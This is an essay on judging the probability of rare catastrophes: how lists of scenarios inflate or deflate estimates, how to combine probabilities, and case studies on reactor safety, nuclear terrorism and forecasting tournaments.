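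Dividing every number by 1.58 brings a total of 158% back to 100%, but it doesn't necessarily recover the original opinion. Suppose an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and 10% for each of three ways it could break up. After the exercise she gives 74% for staying together and 28% for each of the three breakups, which makes 158%. Dividing by 1.58 leaves 47% for staying together and 53% for breaking up. Her chance of a breakup has risen from 30% to 53%, yet the corrected numbers look coherent.

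Tetlock also found that the experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so the exercise made their forecasts less accurate. This finding is weaker than the first. Probabilities for Canada's possible futures that total 158% are wrong whatever happens, but accuracy depends on how events turn out, and the exercise covered only two topics. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by little more than one percentage point, so it was reasonable for an expert to take secession seriously. If Tetlock had run the same exercise on the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, imagining its collapse might have improved the forecasts.

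Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. The book's main finding is that foxes generally forecast better. But in the scenario exercise, the worst affected were foxes who specialized in the country in question. They knew enough to make each story convincing and were open-minded enough to entertain it, whereas hedgehogs dismissed the odder stories, and their estimates moved less.

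Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar difference among professional observers of world politics. Those with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the suggestion that history had nearly gone another way. But Tetlock and Lebow warn that the more effort experts put into exploring such alternatives, the more they risk giving too much probability to too many of them.

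After a month of writing scenarios, a specialist is more likely to overestimate their probabilities if she is well informed and considers many possibilities. Readers normally trust a warning more when it comes from someone with those qualities, and they usually should. The error seems correctable. When Tetlock and his colleagues later trained volunteers for a forecasting tournament, their lessons on scenarios warned against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

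### When naming cases lowers the estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates, so a reader can't just mark down any warning that comes with a long list. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students in Britain and the United States questions about people such as Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others were asked about exactly the same possibilities, but the question named an example, either a typical one ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets").

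Across all the questions, participants gave the plain description an average probability of 56.2% and the version with a typical example nearly the same, 57.3%. With an untypical example, the average fell to 44.6%. The original version of support theory rules out such a drop. Hadjichristidis and his colleagues call the result superadditivity, though the term more often means that the judged probabilities of the parts add up to less than that of the whole.

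They think that people who hear a general description consider only a few typical examples. Naming a typical example changes nothing, because people were already thinking of something like it, but an untypical example takes the place of a typical one. A resident who hears "flood" probably thinks of a hurricane. If the question is instead about "a flood because a runaway barge hits the floodwall, or for some other reason", she may think mostly about the barge and give a lower number. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Naming typical cases had no effect, and naming untypical ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease".

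An atypical example can also raise the estimate if the evidence for it seems stronger than the evidence for the examples it displaces. The hung jury may have worked this way. So the effect of a list depends partly on whether its examples are stronger or weaker than those the reader would have thought of unaided, and you can't tell that from the list's length.

Another condition in the 2001 experiment bears on Schneier's claim. Some students spent a minute memorizing a list of words that included "horses" and then answered the plain question about pets. Their average estimate was 55.0%, about the same as for students who had seen no list. Having an example in mind did not change the estimate unless the example was part of the question. This is weak evidence against the idea that security specialists must overestimate burglary because they think about break-ins so much, since memorizing a word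 for a minute is very different from spending a career working out how to steal things.

The variety of the listed examples also affects the estimate. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked Italians how likely it was that a businessman would travel to a European city in the next month. One version of the question mentioned Warsaw, Budapest and Prague, and another mentioned Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, but both added "or some other European city". Across twelve such questions, people who read varied examples gave estimates about five percentage points higher than people who read similar ones. A pilot also included a version with no examples, and its average estimate fell between the other two.

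Misunderstood questions don't seem to explain the effect. Some people who saw three eastern cities may have thought the question was about Eastern Europe. Such misunderstandings occurred for a few questions, but the effect was about as large for the others. In a final experiment, the researchers used a lottery in which the right answer was obvious. There are a hundred tickets, and one person owns all those numbered above 50, so his chance of winning is 50%. One group estimated his chance of winning with ticket 70, 72, 74 or any of his other tickets, and another group his chance with 57, 74, 89 or any of his others. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first group averaged 3.68 and the second 3.98. The researchers never found out why varied examples raised the estimates. People who saw them thought of further examples from slightly more categories, but this did not account for their higher estimates.

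These effects are small, and few participants had any reason to care about the answers. But real warnings could plausibly have the same effect. A report that lists a cyberattack, a crop disease and a solar storm will probably make the total danger seem bigger than one that lists three kinds of cyberattack, even if the overall probabilities are equal.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that the conflicting results may come from two ways of combining evidence. People may add up the support for each case when they think about frequencies or reasons, but take an average when they think about how well a case fits a description, as with Sarah and the horses. Suppose someone scores two serious dangers at 8 each and then thinks of a third that scores only 2. Adding raises her overall score from 16 to 18, but averaging lowers it from 8 to 6, so thinking of the extra danger makes her feel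 safer.

### Programmers who listed more risks

Something like this may have happened in four experiments by Magne Jørgensen, a Norwegian software researcher. Programmers tend to underestimate how long their work will take, by about 30% on average, and an obvious remedy is to have them think about what could go wrong before they estimate. Jørgensen found in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism of and Over-Confidence* (2010) that this could make the underestimates worse.

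In each experiment, Jørgensen randomly divided professionals into two groups. One group named one risk, or at most three, and the other looked for more. In the first three experiments, the participants then estimated how many hours they would need to build a small system and their chance of success, which mainly meant keeping the error or overrun within 25%. In the fourth, project managers estimated the chance that the next year's project management conference would attract at least 200 people and satisfy them.

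| Participants | Average risks named (short list / long list) | Median hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

The people with longer lists were more optimistic on almost every measure, and they were probably wrong. Four companies had already built the system that the Polish developers were estimating, in a median time of about 700 hours. Three of the four had overrun their own estimates by much more than 25%. The conference in Norway had drawn fewer than 200 people that year, so it would have failed the test for success.

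The statistical evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the longer list had no effect. Jørgensen's ranged from 0.05 to 0.3, even though he counted only differences in the direction he had predicted, so most of the results could easily be chance on their own. He reasonably argues that four results in the same direction are unlikely to be an accident. Stouffer's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives about 0.02 for his four results on the chance of success and about 0.06 for his three on hours. This is moderate evidence that the longer list had some effect.

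It is less clear that the extra risks caused it. In Vietnam and Poland, the developers with longer lists also had a checklist and had to spend at least five minutes remembering similar work and what had gone wrong with it. Thinking about jobs they had eventually finished may have reassured them. In all three experiments with developers, those with longer lists rated their own competence higher. In Vietnam, 79% of them called it good or very good, against 60% of the others.

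That fits one of Jørgensen's explanations, that people who study a risk feel they control it. Another is that people list the worst risks first and trivial ones last, so the trivial ones are freshest in their minds when they estimate. In Poland, 15 of the developers with longer lists rated the first risk they named as highly severe, and only 3 rated the last one that way. He compares this to an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water slowly warmed. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more total pain, because it ended better.

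A third explanation is that a long list is hard to write. Sanna and Schwarz found in 2004 that students who had to name twelve ways to fail an exam expected better results than students who named three. Three are easy to think of, but someone struggling to think of a ninth may conclude that failing must be difficult. Jørgensen could not say which of these explanations was right, and all of them may be.

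He qualifies the finding by noting that his developers worked under time pressure on simple systems, gave their estimates immediately after listing the risks, and seldom discovered anything important by listing more. If the fourth risk had been serious and previously unnoticed, the longer list would presumably have raised their estimates, as it should. He doesn't recommend shorter lists. He advises developers to estimate the work as if nothing will go wrong, then add the expected extra work from each risk, and finally add something for risks they haven't thought of. With this method, a longer list always produces a larger estimate. That should help optimistic programmers, but it could inflate the total for people like Tetlock's experts, who may set each added item too high.

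### Schneier's opposite conclusion

Schneier discussed an earlier version of Jørgensen's paper in a 2009 essay, *Imagining Threats*. The Department of Homeland Security had hired science fiction writers to spend a day inventing ways for terrorists to attack America, which Schneier had called embarrassing at the time. He blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 on failures at the FBI and some luck on the attackers' part, not on a failure of imagination. He thought more imagination would produce more movie plots and more fear. He said Jørgensen's paper gave "some insight into why this is so", which is surprising, since Jørgensen had found that people who imagined more problems worried less.

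Schneier acknowledges this but argues that the same biases have the reverse effect when the subject is terrorism. Programmers who study their risks feel more in control, but people who think about terrorist plots feel less so. Programmers finish their lists with minor problems, whereas people who list terrorist attacks start with the serious threats and finish with outlandish ones. The last items are the easiest to remember, so programmers remember minor problems while the others remember frightening plots. He is also sure there is an anchoring effect, in which a number people have just heard pulls their estimates towards it. If the writers produce 137 threats, people will think there are more threats than they otherwise would.

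The argument about control is plausible. A programmer can fix a risk she has identified, but a citizen who reads about poisoned reservoirs can do very little. The argument about the last item is much weaker, because Schneier himself says that movie-plot threats have a low probability. A string of far-fetched plots should lower people's estimate, as the horses did, if they average how likely the items seem, but raise it if they average how frightening the items are. Schneier gives no data on which happens, so somebody would have to test it.

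The anchoring argument rests on a confusion between the number of threats and the chance that one will occur. If each of the 137 plots had a one-in-a-million chance and no two could happen together, the chance of any of them happening would be about 0.014%. As Schneier fears, people may well infer that a catastrophe is likely because it could happen in many ways, but an inflated count doesn't establish that they do.

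He also doesn't distinguish between writing a list and reading one. If the difficulty of listing reassured Sanna and Schwarz's students, a science fiction writer struggling to think of a fortieth plot might decide that terrorism is harder than it looks. An official who reads all forty doesn't experience that difficulty and sees only how many there are. This could make officials more fearful than the writers, but nobody in these experiments read someone else's list of attacks.

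A smaller problem with what Schneier took from Jørgensen is that Jørgensen did not study complete risk analysis, as he says in the published paper. The version Schneier read had "risk analysis" in its title. In the abstract of what appears to be the same version, quoted in the blog post *Interesting article on risk management in software development* (2009), Jørgensen blames "common risk analysis processes". Only the Polish developers with longer lists had to rate how likely and how severe each risk was, and only as low, medium or high. A security assessment should go much further, and careful work on likelihood and severity is largely what separates it from a movie plot. Schneier does mention that the paper has many caveats, and he grants that inventing scenarios can be useful in counterterrorism.

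Schneier may still be right about terrorism. Tetlock's results support him much better than Jørgensen's do, because Tetlock's experts imagined dramatic events they could not control and their estimates went up. But they were political analysts doing an unfamiliar exercise. Jørgensen tested programmers and project managers, and most of the others tested students or members of the public. None of them tested people who look for security failures every day. Such people might have considered so many disasters that their estimates are permanently too high, or they might have learned to discount weaknesses after seeing so many go unexploited. The experiments give no good reason to assume either.

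### Signs that a list has inflated an estimate

The most useful evidence is an estimate from before the list existed. Take the imaginary engineer whose annual figure for a flood rose from 0.5% to 5% after the Hurricane Pam rehearsal. If she can point to nothing she learned except new scenarios, there is a simple check. Adding a new route to disaster cannot raise the total by more than the probability of that route:

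P(A or B) − P(A) ≤ P(B).

If the only new route is that the pumps lose power, she must believe that the probability of a flood from power loss alone is at least 4.5% a year, or about once every 22 years. If she finds that absurd, the list has inflated her estimate. If there are several new routes, their probabilities must add up to at least the rise in her estimate. An estimate can pass this check and still be too high, because she may have overestimated each route, as the physicians overestimated each outcome.

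If no earlier estimate exists, an analyst can ask for the probability of every outcome, including the one in which nothing much happens, and add them up. If the outcomes don't overlap, a total well above 100% is a clear sign that some of the estimates are too high. This works best when different people estimate different outcomes, because someone who can see all her own numbers will usually make them add up to 100% without necessarily making them accurate. Overlapping outcomes can inflate the total even when each estimate is accurate. For example, "the pumps lose power" and "a hurricane hits the city" can happen on the same night, and adding their probabilities counts that night twice.

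An estimate for a specific scenario should never exceed the estimate for the broader event that includes it. If a forecaster gives 3% to a flood caused by a hurricane after giving 2% to a flood from any cause, at least one number is wrong, more likely the one for the vivid hurricane scenario. It also helps to list how the disaster could fail to happen in as much detail as how it could happen. If the estimate falls sharply after someone names four ways the levees could hold, the original estimate probably depended on a one-sided list.

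A list alone is not a reason to lower an estimate. Jørgensen's developers made estimates that were too low, and people who saw the shortened fault tree assigned far too little probability to the causes it left out. A warning that names three ways to fail and puts "everything else" at 1% may be too low for the same reason, especially if the system is new and people have seen few of its failures.

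## Turn the list into a number, and say how far to trust it

Assigning probabilities to a list of possible failures turns it into a forecast. People often do this badly, partly because naming a particular failure can shift their estimate of the overall probability, but keeping careful track of the probabilities prevents much of the error.

Suppose engineers want to estimate the chance of a disastrous flood in a coastal city next year. They list three causes: water comes over the levees, a floodwall gives way, or the pumps fail. All three could happen in one storm, so the engineers count each flood only under whatever went wrong first. They add "something unlisted" and "no disastrous flood". Exactly one of the five must happen, so their probabilities must total 100%.

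Before filling in any numbers, the engineers should look up how often such floods have happened. Suppose ten similar cities had a total of eight in the past forty years. That is eight floods in 400 city-years, or 2% a year per city. Two of the eight had causes nobody had planned for. The engineers therefore start with 2% for floods from all causes and reserve a quarter of it for causes missing from their list.

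| What happens next year | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| Water comes over the levees | 0.8% |
| A floodwall gives way | 0.4% |
| The pumps fail | 0.3% |
| Something unlisted | 0.5% |
| No disastrous flood | 98% |

Someone who tells a vivid story about the pumps can now move probability from one row to another, but she can't raise the total without explaining why this city is more dangerous than the other ten. She may have a good explanation, such as levees that have sunk by a metre, and then the total should go up.

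The engineers should also ask colleagues who have not seen the list to estimate the chance of a disastrous flood. That answer can stand in for an estimate made before the list existed. If the colleagues say 2% and the engineers say 9%, the higher estimate is justified only if whatever the colleagues overlooked adds seven percentage points to the risk.

Eight floods is also a small number, so the annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%, and the engineers should report that range. Even a record with no floods puts a limit on the rate. If n years pass without a flood, an annual rate above roughly 3/n is hard to believe, because a rate that high would have had less than a 5% chance of producing none. With 400 flood-free years, that limit is 0.75%, but the engineers could not tell from the record whether the true rate was 0.5% or one in a million.

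### Combining routes and steps

When several independent routes lead to the same disaster, the easiest way to combine them is to work out the chance that all of them fail to happen. For twenty routes with probability p each, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^20.

If each scenario has a 2% chance, the total is 33%, but at 0.2% each it is 4%. Few people can tell which of those two chances a scenario they have just invented deserves.

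The formula also assumes that the routes have nothing to do with one another. Without that assumption, all one can say is that

largest single probability ≤ chance of at least one ≤ sum of the probabilities.

If each of twenty routes to a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is between 2% and 40%. It is 40% if no two can happen together, and 2% if a single cause, such as a hurricane of a certain size, brings on all twenty or none. An analyst who treats twenty effects of the same hurricane as independent will report a risk about sixteen times too high.

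With backup systems, the same mistake makes the risk look too low. If a city floods only when two pumps both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01% if the failures are independent. If both pumps depend on one power line, the chance could be as high as 1%.

If a disaster requires several things to go wrong in turn, its probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 60% give under 5%, although most people would call a step likely at either figure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying six steps. Each step's probability must assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which often makes it higher than it would be alone. For example, a burglar who has got past the guard and the alarm is probably better than average at opening safes. A small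 product applies only to that sequence of steps, so the disaster could still be likely if it can happen in some other way.

People make both kinds of mistake when they combine probabilities by feel. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed volunteers sets of three partly black spinners and asked how likely all three arrows were to stop on black. Others got the same problem as a lottery or as bare percentages. The answer can never exceed the chance for the least likely spinner, but only 22% of participants respected that limit in all twelve sets. Even those who mostly respected it gave average estimates of at least 1% for combinations whose true chance was 0.2%.

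Fischhoff then asked how likely it was that at least one of the twelve sets would come up all black. This time people's answers were too low, given the probabilities they had just assigned to the separate sets. So people overestimate the chance that every event in a long chain will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will. A critic who feels that a list of twenty small dangers can't amount to much may be making the second mistake.

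Probabilities for separate years combine in the same way as those for separate routes. If the annual probability is f and stays the same, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63.4% over a century. Adding the annual probabilities would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. A warning that gives a probability without a time period is therefore almost useless.

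### Whether the bookkeeping helps

The best evidence that people can learn some of this comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to one of two short courses or to no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Most of the volunteers were Americans, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. About 1,600 of them took part in this experiment in the first year.

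The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures and draw decision trees. It also taught them not to overpredict change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar things had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. These were the average first-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

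| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario course | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability course | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, scenario course | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability course | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, scenario training worked better than no training (t = 3.25), and probability training worked better than scenario training by a smaller margin (t = 2.23, p = 0.026). The gains were modest, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with none. The researchers dropped the scenario course in the second year, when probability training again worked better than no training.

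Tetlock's Canadian experts became less accurate after writing scenarios, while these volunteers became more accurate after a course that encouraged them to imagine more futures. The rules about totals may explain the difference, but nobody can be sure, because no group learned to write scenarios without also learning the rules, and the two studies differed in many other ways.

The tournament is also weak evidence about catastrophes. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and a typical one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. Another asked whether anybody would die in a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the same date. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such things happened, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard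 officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This shows that forecasters who reason well can still miss a rare event, although one surprise doesn't show that 20% was a bad estimate.

Brier scores also do little to distinguish between small probabilities. If a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0002 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000002. Their forecasts differ by a factor of ten, but even hundreds of questions might not be enough to show who was right.

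### Estimates nine orders of magnitude apart

This is a problem for Schneier, because the probabilities he wants people to weigh may be little better than the worst cases they imagine when a disaster has never happened. He knew about the difficulty. A year before his CNN essay, he posted the abstract of a paper on why people should distrust very low estimates (Schneier, 2009, *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*).

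Nuclear terrorism is the worst documented case of this. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) collects published estimates of how likely a terrorist group is to set off a nuclear weapon. At the low end, the political scientist John Mueller put the chance at about one in three billion. Graham Allison, another political scientist, thought an attack more likely than not. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a billion. Part of the gap comes from Downes and Hobbs carelessly treating both figures as annual. Allison was writing about the decade ahead, which would make his figure about 7% a year. Correcting this shrinks the gap by less than a factor of ten.

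Much of the rest can come from multiplication. Analysts usually break an attack into steps, such as stealing the uranium, building the bomb and smuggling it to the target, and multiply the chances of success at each step. With twenty steps, the attack has about one chance in 3.5 billion of succeeding if each step has one chance in three, and a 12% chance if each has a 90% chance. Nobody has enough evidence about nuclear terrorists to rule out either one in three or 90% for most of the steps.

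Between these extremes, Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, calculated a 29% chance of an attack within ten years, or a little over 3% a year. His inputs included a 20% chance that a group seeking nuclear material on the black market would get it. Downes and Hobbs point out that the evidence for this figure came from two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and both failed. Bunn acknowledged the limitation and invited readers who disliked his numbers to substitute their own.

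Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't help either. The ordinary average of one in two and one in three billion is about one in four. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for quantities that vary this much, is about one in 77,000. A government could justify very different budgets depending on which average it used.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", one with so little relevant data that any numerical estimate will be misleading. They also doubt that a fixed chain of steps can describe what terrorists do, since terrorists change their plans when a step gets harder. They would still use the models, but to find out where experts disagree. This is good advice because if Allison and Mueller mostly disagree about whether a group could build a working bomb, a government can learn more by consulting weapons engineers than by getting another estimate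 of the overall probability.

But Downes and Hobbs go too far if they mean that nobody should use a probability. A government has to decide how much to spend on guarding uranium, and its budget will imply some view of the risk whether or not anyone writes it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but decision-makers have "no alternative to working with these rough materials". An honest official would write down a range, however wide, and check whether her decision changes within it.

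### Reactors and their record

Nuclear power is a fairer test of such numbers, because engineers made predictions and reactors then ran for decades. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used a worst case as a design requirement. A builder had to show that the plant would protect the public even in a "maximum credible accident", usually the sudden break of a large coolant pipe. One early British risk analyst recalled criticizing this approach in a 1968 paper for hiding the importance of milder accidents, which happen more often and so determine how reliable most of a plant's safety systems need to be. His account is in a comment under *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a blog post from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's role as regulator.

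Another British expert, F. R. Farmer, had proposed in 1967 that regulators should base the radioactive release they would tolerate from an accident on how likely that accident was. But engineers did not yet have trustworthy probabilities to use with such a rule. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, engineers used fault trees only to compare designs, because data were so limited and unforeseen mishaps were a real possibility.

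The AEC then recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the risk of a major accident by adding up many chains of component failures. Stephen Hanauer, a safety expert at the commission, was persuaded but uneasy. According to the American Nuclear Society, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* came out in 1975. According to the NRC's history page, *Reactor Safety Study*, officials had wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, and critics attacked the study so fiercely that the NRC disavowed its executive summary. In 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Wellock notes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen's team had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Wellock is the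 NRC's historian, so he is hardly a neutral source, but the accident supports him. By looking at likelihood, Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to an undramatic failure that regulators could miss if they concentrated on a break in the biggest pipe.

The team's list was still incomplete. In a later study, the NRC reported that experience had uncovered failures engineers understood less well in 1975, including leaking pump seals and single faults that disable several systems at once. These belonged under "something unlisted". Engineers had also discovered new ways to rescue a reactor in trouble, so not all the omissions made the original estimate too low.

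Early assessments predicted about one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, and later ones about one in 20,000. These figures come from *Nuclear Power Is Not Safe* (2019), a CleanTechnica opinion piece critical of nuclear power. By 2019 the world's plants had run for about 17,000 reactor-years, so the early rate implies 1.7 damaged cores and the later one 0.85. There were actually five, not counting smaller cases of fuel damage in early reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

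Whether five is too many depends on how one counts Fukushima. If the early rate were right and accidents were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 3%, which is strong evidence that the rate was too low. But the same tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of at least that many would be about 24%, which is quite compatible with the prediction. The later rate fits worse on either count. The comparison is also a bit unfair because Chernobyl was a Soviet design very unlike the American plants that Rasmussen studied.

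On this evidence, the early prediction was too low by a factor of roughly two to three. That error is serious for a regulator, but far smaller than the disagreement about nuclear terrorism. Reactor engineers had failure records for valves and pumps, and nobody has comparable records for terrorists building bombs.

Estimates for single plants can be much less stable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, which is highly critical of the industry, describes two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, then recalculated and found it only twice as likely. In a later blog post, the group attributed the gap in such early studies to immature models and scarce data, and said both had improved a lot.

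Extremely low estimates deserve more suspicion. The French company Areva claimed that its EPR reactor would damage its core once in 1.6 million years, according to WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a summary by an anti-nuclear group. Anyone who accepts that number is trusting the argument behind it, because experience can't confirm it. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take nearly five million reactor-years without an accident, or about 11,000 years for a fleet as large as today's.

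### Allowing for a flawed argument

In the paper that Schneier posted, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that such an argument is wrong. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe X, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument A is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

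Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed and, if so, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe would happen. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's overall estimate is about a thousand times higher than the report's.

Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that an expert argument is flawed is generous to the experts. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get 1% or 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model fits the case and whether the calculations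 are correct. An argument with a 99% chance of passing each test has about a 3% chance of failing at least one.

The correction makes a large difference to Areva's claim. Allow a 10% chance that its analysts missed something important, and suppose that in that case the reactor would be about as dangerous as reactors have been so far, at one damaged core in 5,000 years. Then

0.9 × 1/1,600,000 + 0.1 × 1/5,000 ≈ 1/49,000.

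That is 33 times the company's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. A better calculation of pump failures would hardly change it, but a separate analysis by people using different methods could change it a lot, because two independent analyses are less likely to both be wrong.

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support that number as an overall probability, even if every step happens to be right.

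Allowing for error pushes an estimate of one in a billion up, because there is almost no room below it, whereas a flaw could as easily have made an estimate of 40% too high as too low. Very high estimates should come down. If someone argues that catastrophe is 95% likely, and a reader thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being unsound and would say 5% if it were, the reader should say 77%. For ordinary probabilities, the correction hardly matters if flaws are rare. Ord and his colleagues give the example of 10% becoming 10.001%.

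The correction can also be abused. Someone who wants a far-fetched disaster taken seriously can always claim a one in a thousand chance that the reassuring argument is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. This method gives every imagined disaster a probability of at least one in a million, so it is still possibilistic thinking, even though it uses a formula. Anyone who uses the correction needs to justify P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong. When a safety argument fails, we are left with the reasons for concern we had before we heard it, and for most imagined disasters we had very few. A flaw in a reactor's safety analysis is more worrying because we know that reactors melt down.

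### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Some long-range forecasts of uncommon events are informative. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all the answers.

The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to those in which it didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists did no better than the other forecasters. Both groups beat a formula that gave every case the average rate of change, even though the formula used the rate for a period that hadn't yet happened when the forecasters answered.

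Tetlock and his colleagues did not find that the specialists inflated the risks that made their work important, although they had expected to. The proliferation specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about one percentage point on average, against three for everyone else. When they put a country's chance of proliferating above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The border specialists' estimates were, if anything, slightly too low.

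The evidence is thin, though. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 of the 47 were proliferation specialists. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with nothing between 0% and 10%. The researchers deliberately chose slow changes that were neither very rare nor very common, and they left out countries such as Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. Being right about Pakistan is much better evidence that a forecaster knew about Pakistan than that they could tell a 1% disaster from a 0.01% one.

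In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely a nuclear war was within ten years. The proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance on average, and the others 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists got better scores. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, with the same knowledge and reasoning. When a catastrophe has not happened, the best score always goes to whoever gave the lowest probability, even if they had no reason for choosing it.

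## Ask whether anyone is searching for the failure

The rarity of a failure is less reassuring when someone is searching for it, as a burglar looks for the weakest window. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 possible inputs and exactly one of them makes it fail. An input picked at random causes the failure 0.1% of the time, but someone who can try all 1,000 is certain to find it.

A passer-by who spins the dials of a three-dial bicycle lock once has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it. A thief who needs three seconds for each combination can try them all in 50 minutes. If the lock is badly made and each dial clicks at the right digit, he can solve the dials one at a time in at most 30 tries.

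The number of tries therefore matters as much as the number of weaknesses. A searcher who never repeats a try and learns nothing from his failures has a k/N chance of finding one bad option among N in k tries. If a phone with a four-digit code erases itself after ten wrong guesses, a thief who guesses blindly has 10 chances in 10,000, or 0.1%, the same as the passer-by with the bicycle lock. Because the designer limited the number of guesses, the rarity of the correct code protects the phone.

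### The chance that anyone attacks

An adversary is a person or system that searches for a failure and tries to cause it. Security analysts usually assume an adversary exists and ask how well the system under attack would hold up. Their answer is the probability of failure if somebody attacks, which people easily mistake for the overall probability of failure.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of facing a determined attacker next year. An attacker who comes will break into its payroll system 90% of the time, and if nobody comes the system has a 0.1% chance of failing by accident. The overall chance of failure is

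0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0909,

or about 9%. A consultant who tells the board 90% has exaggerated the risk tenfold. An engineer who ignores attackers and says 0.1% is too low by a factor of about 90, which is the worse mistake here.

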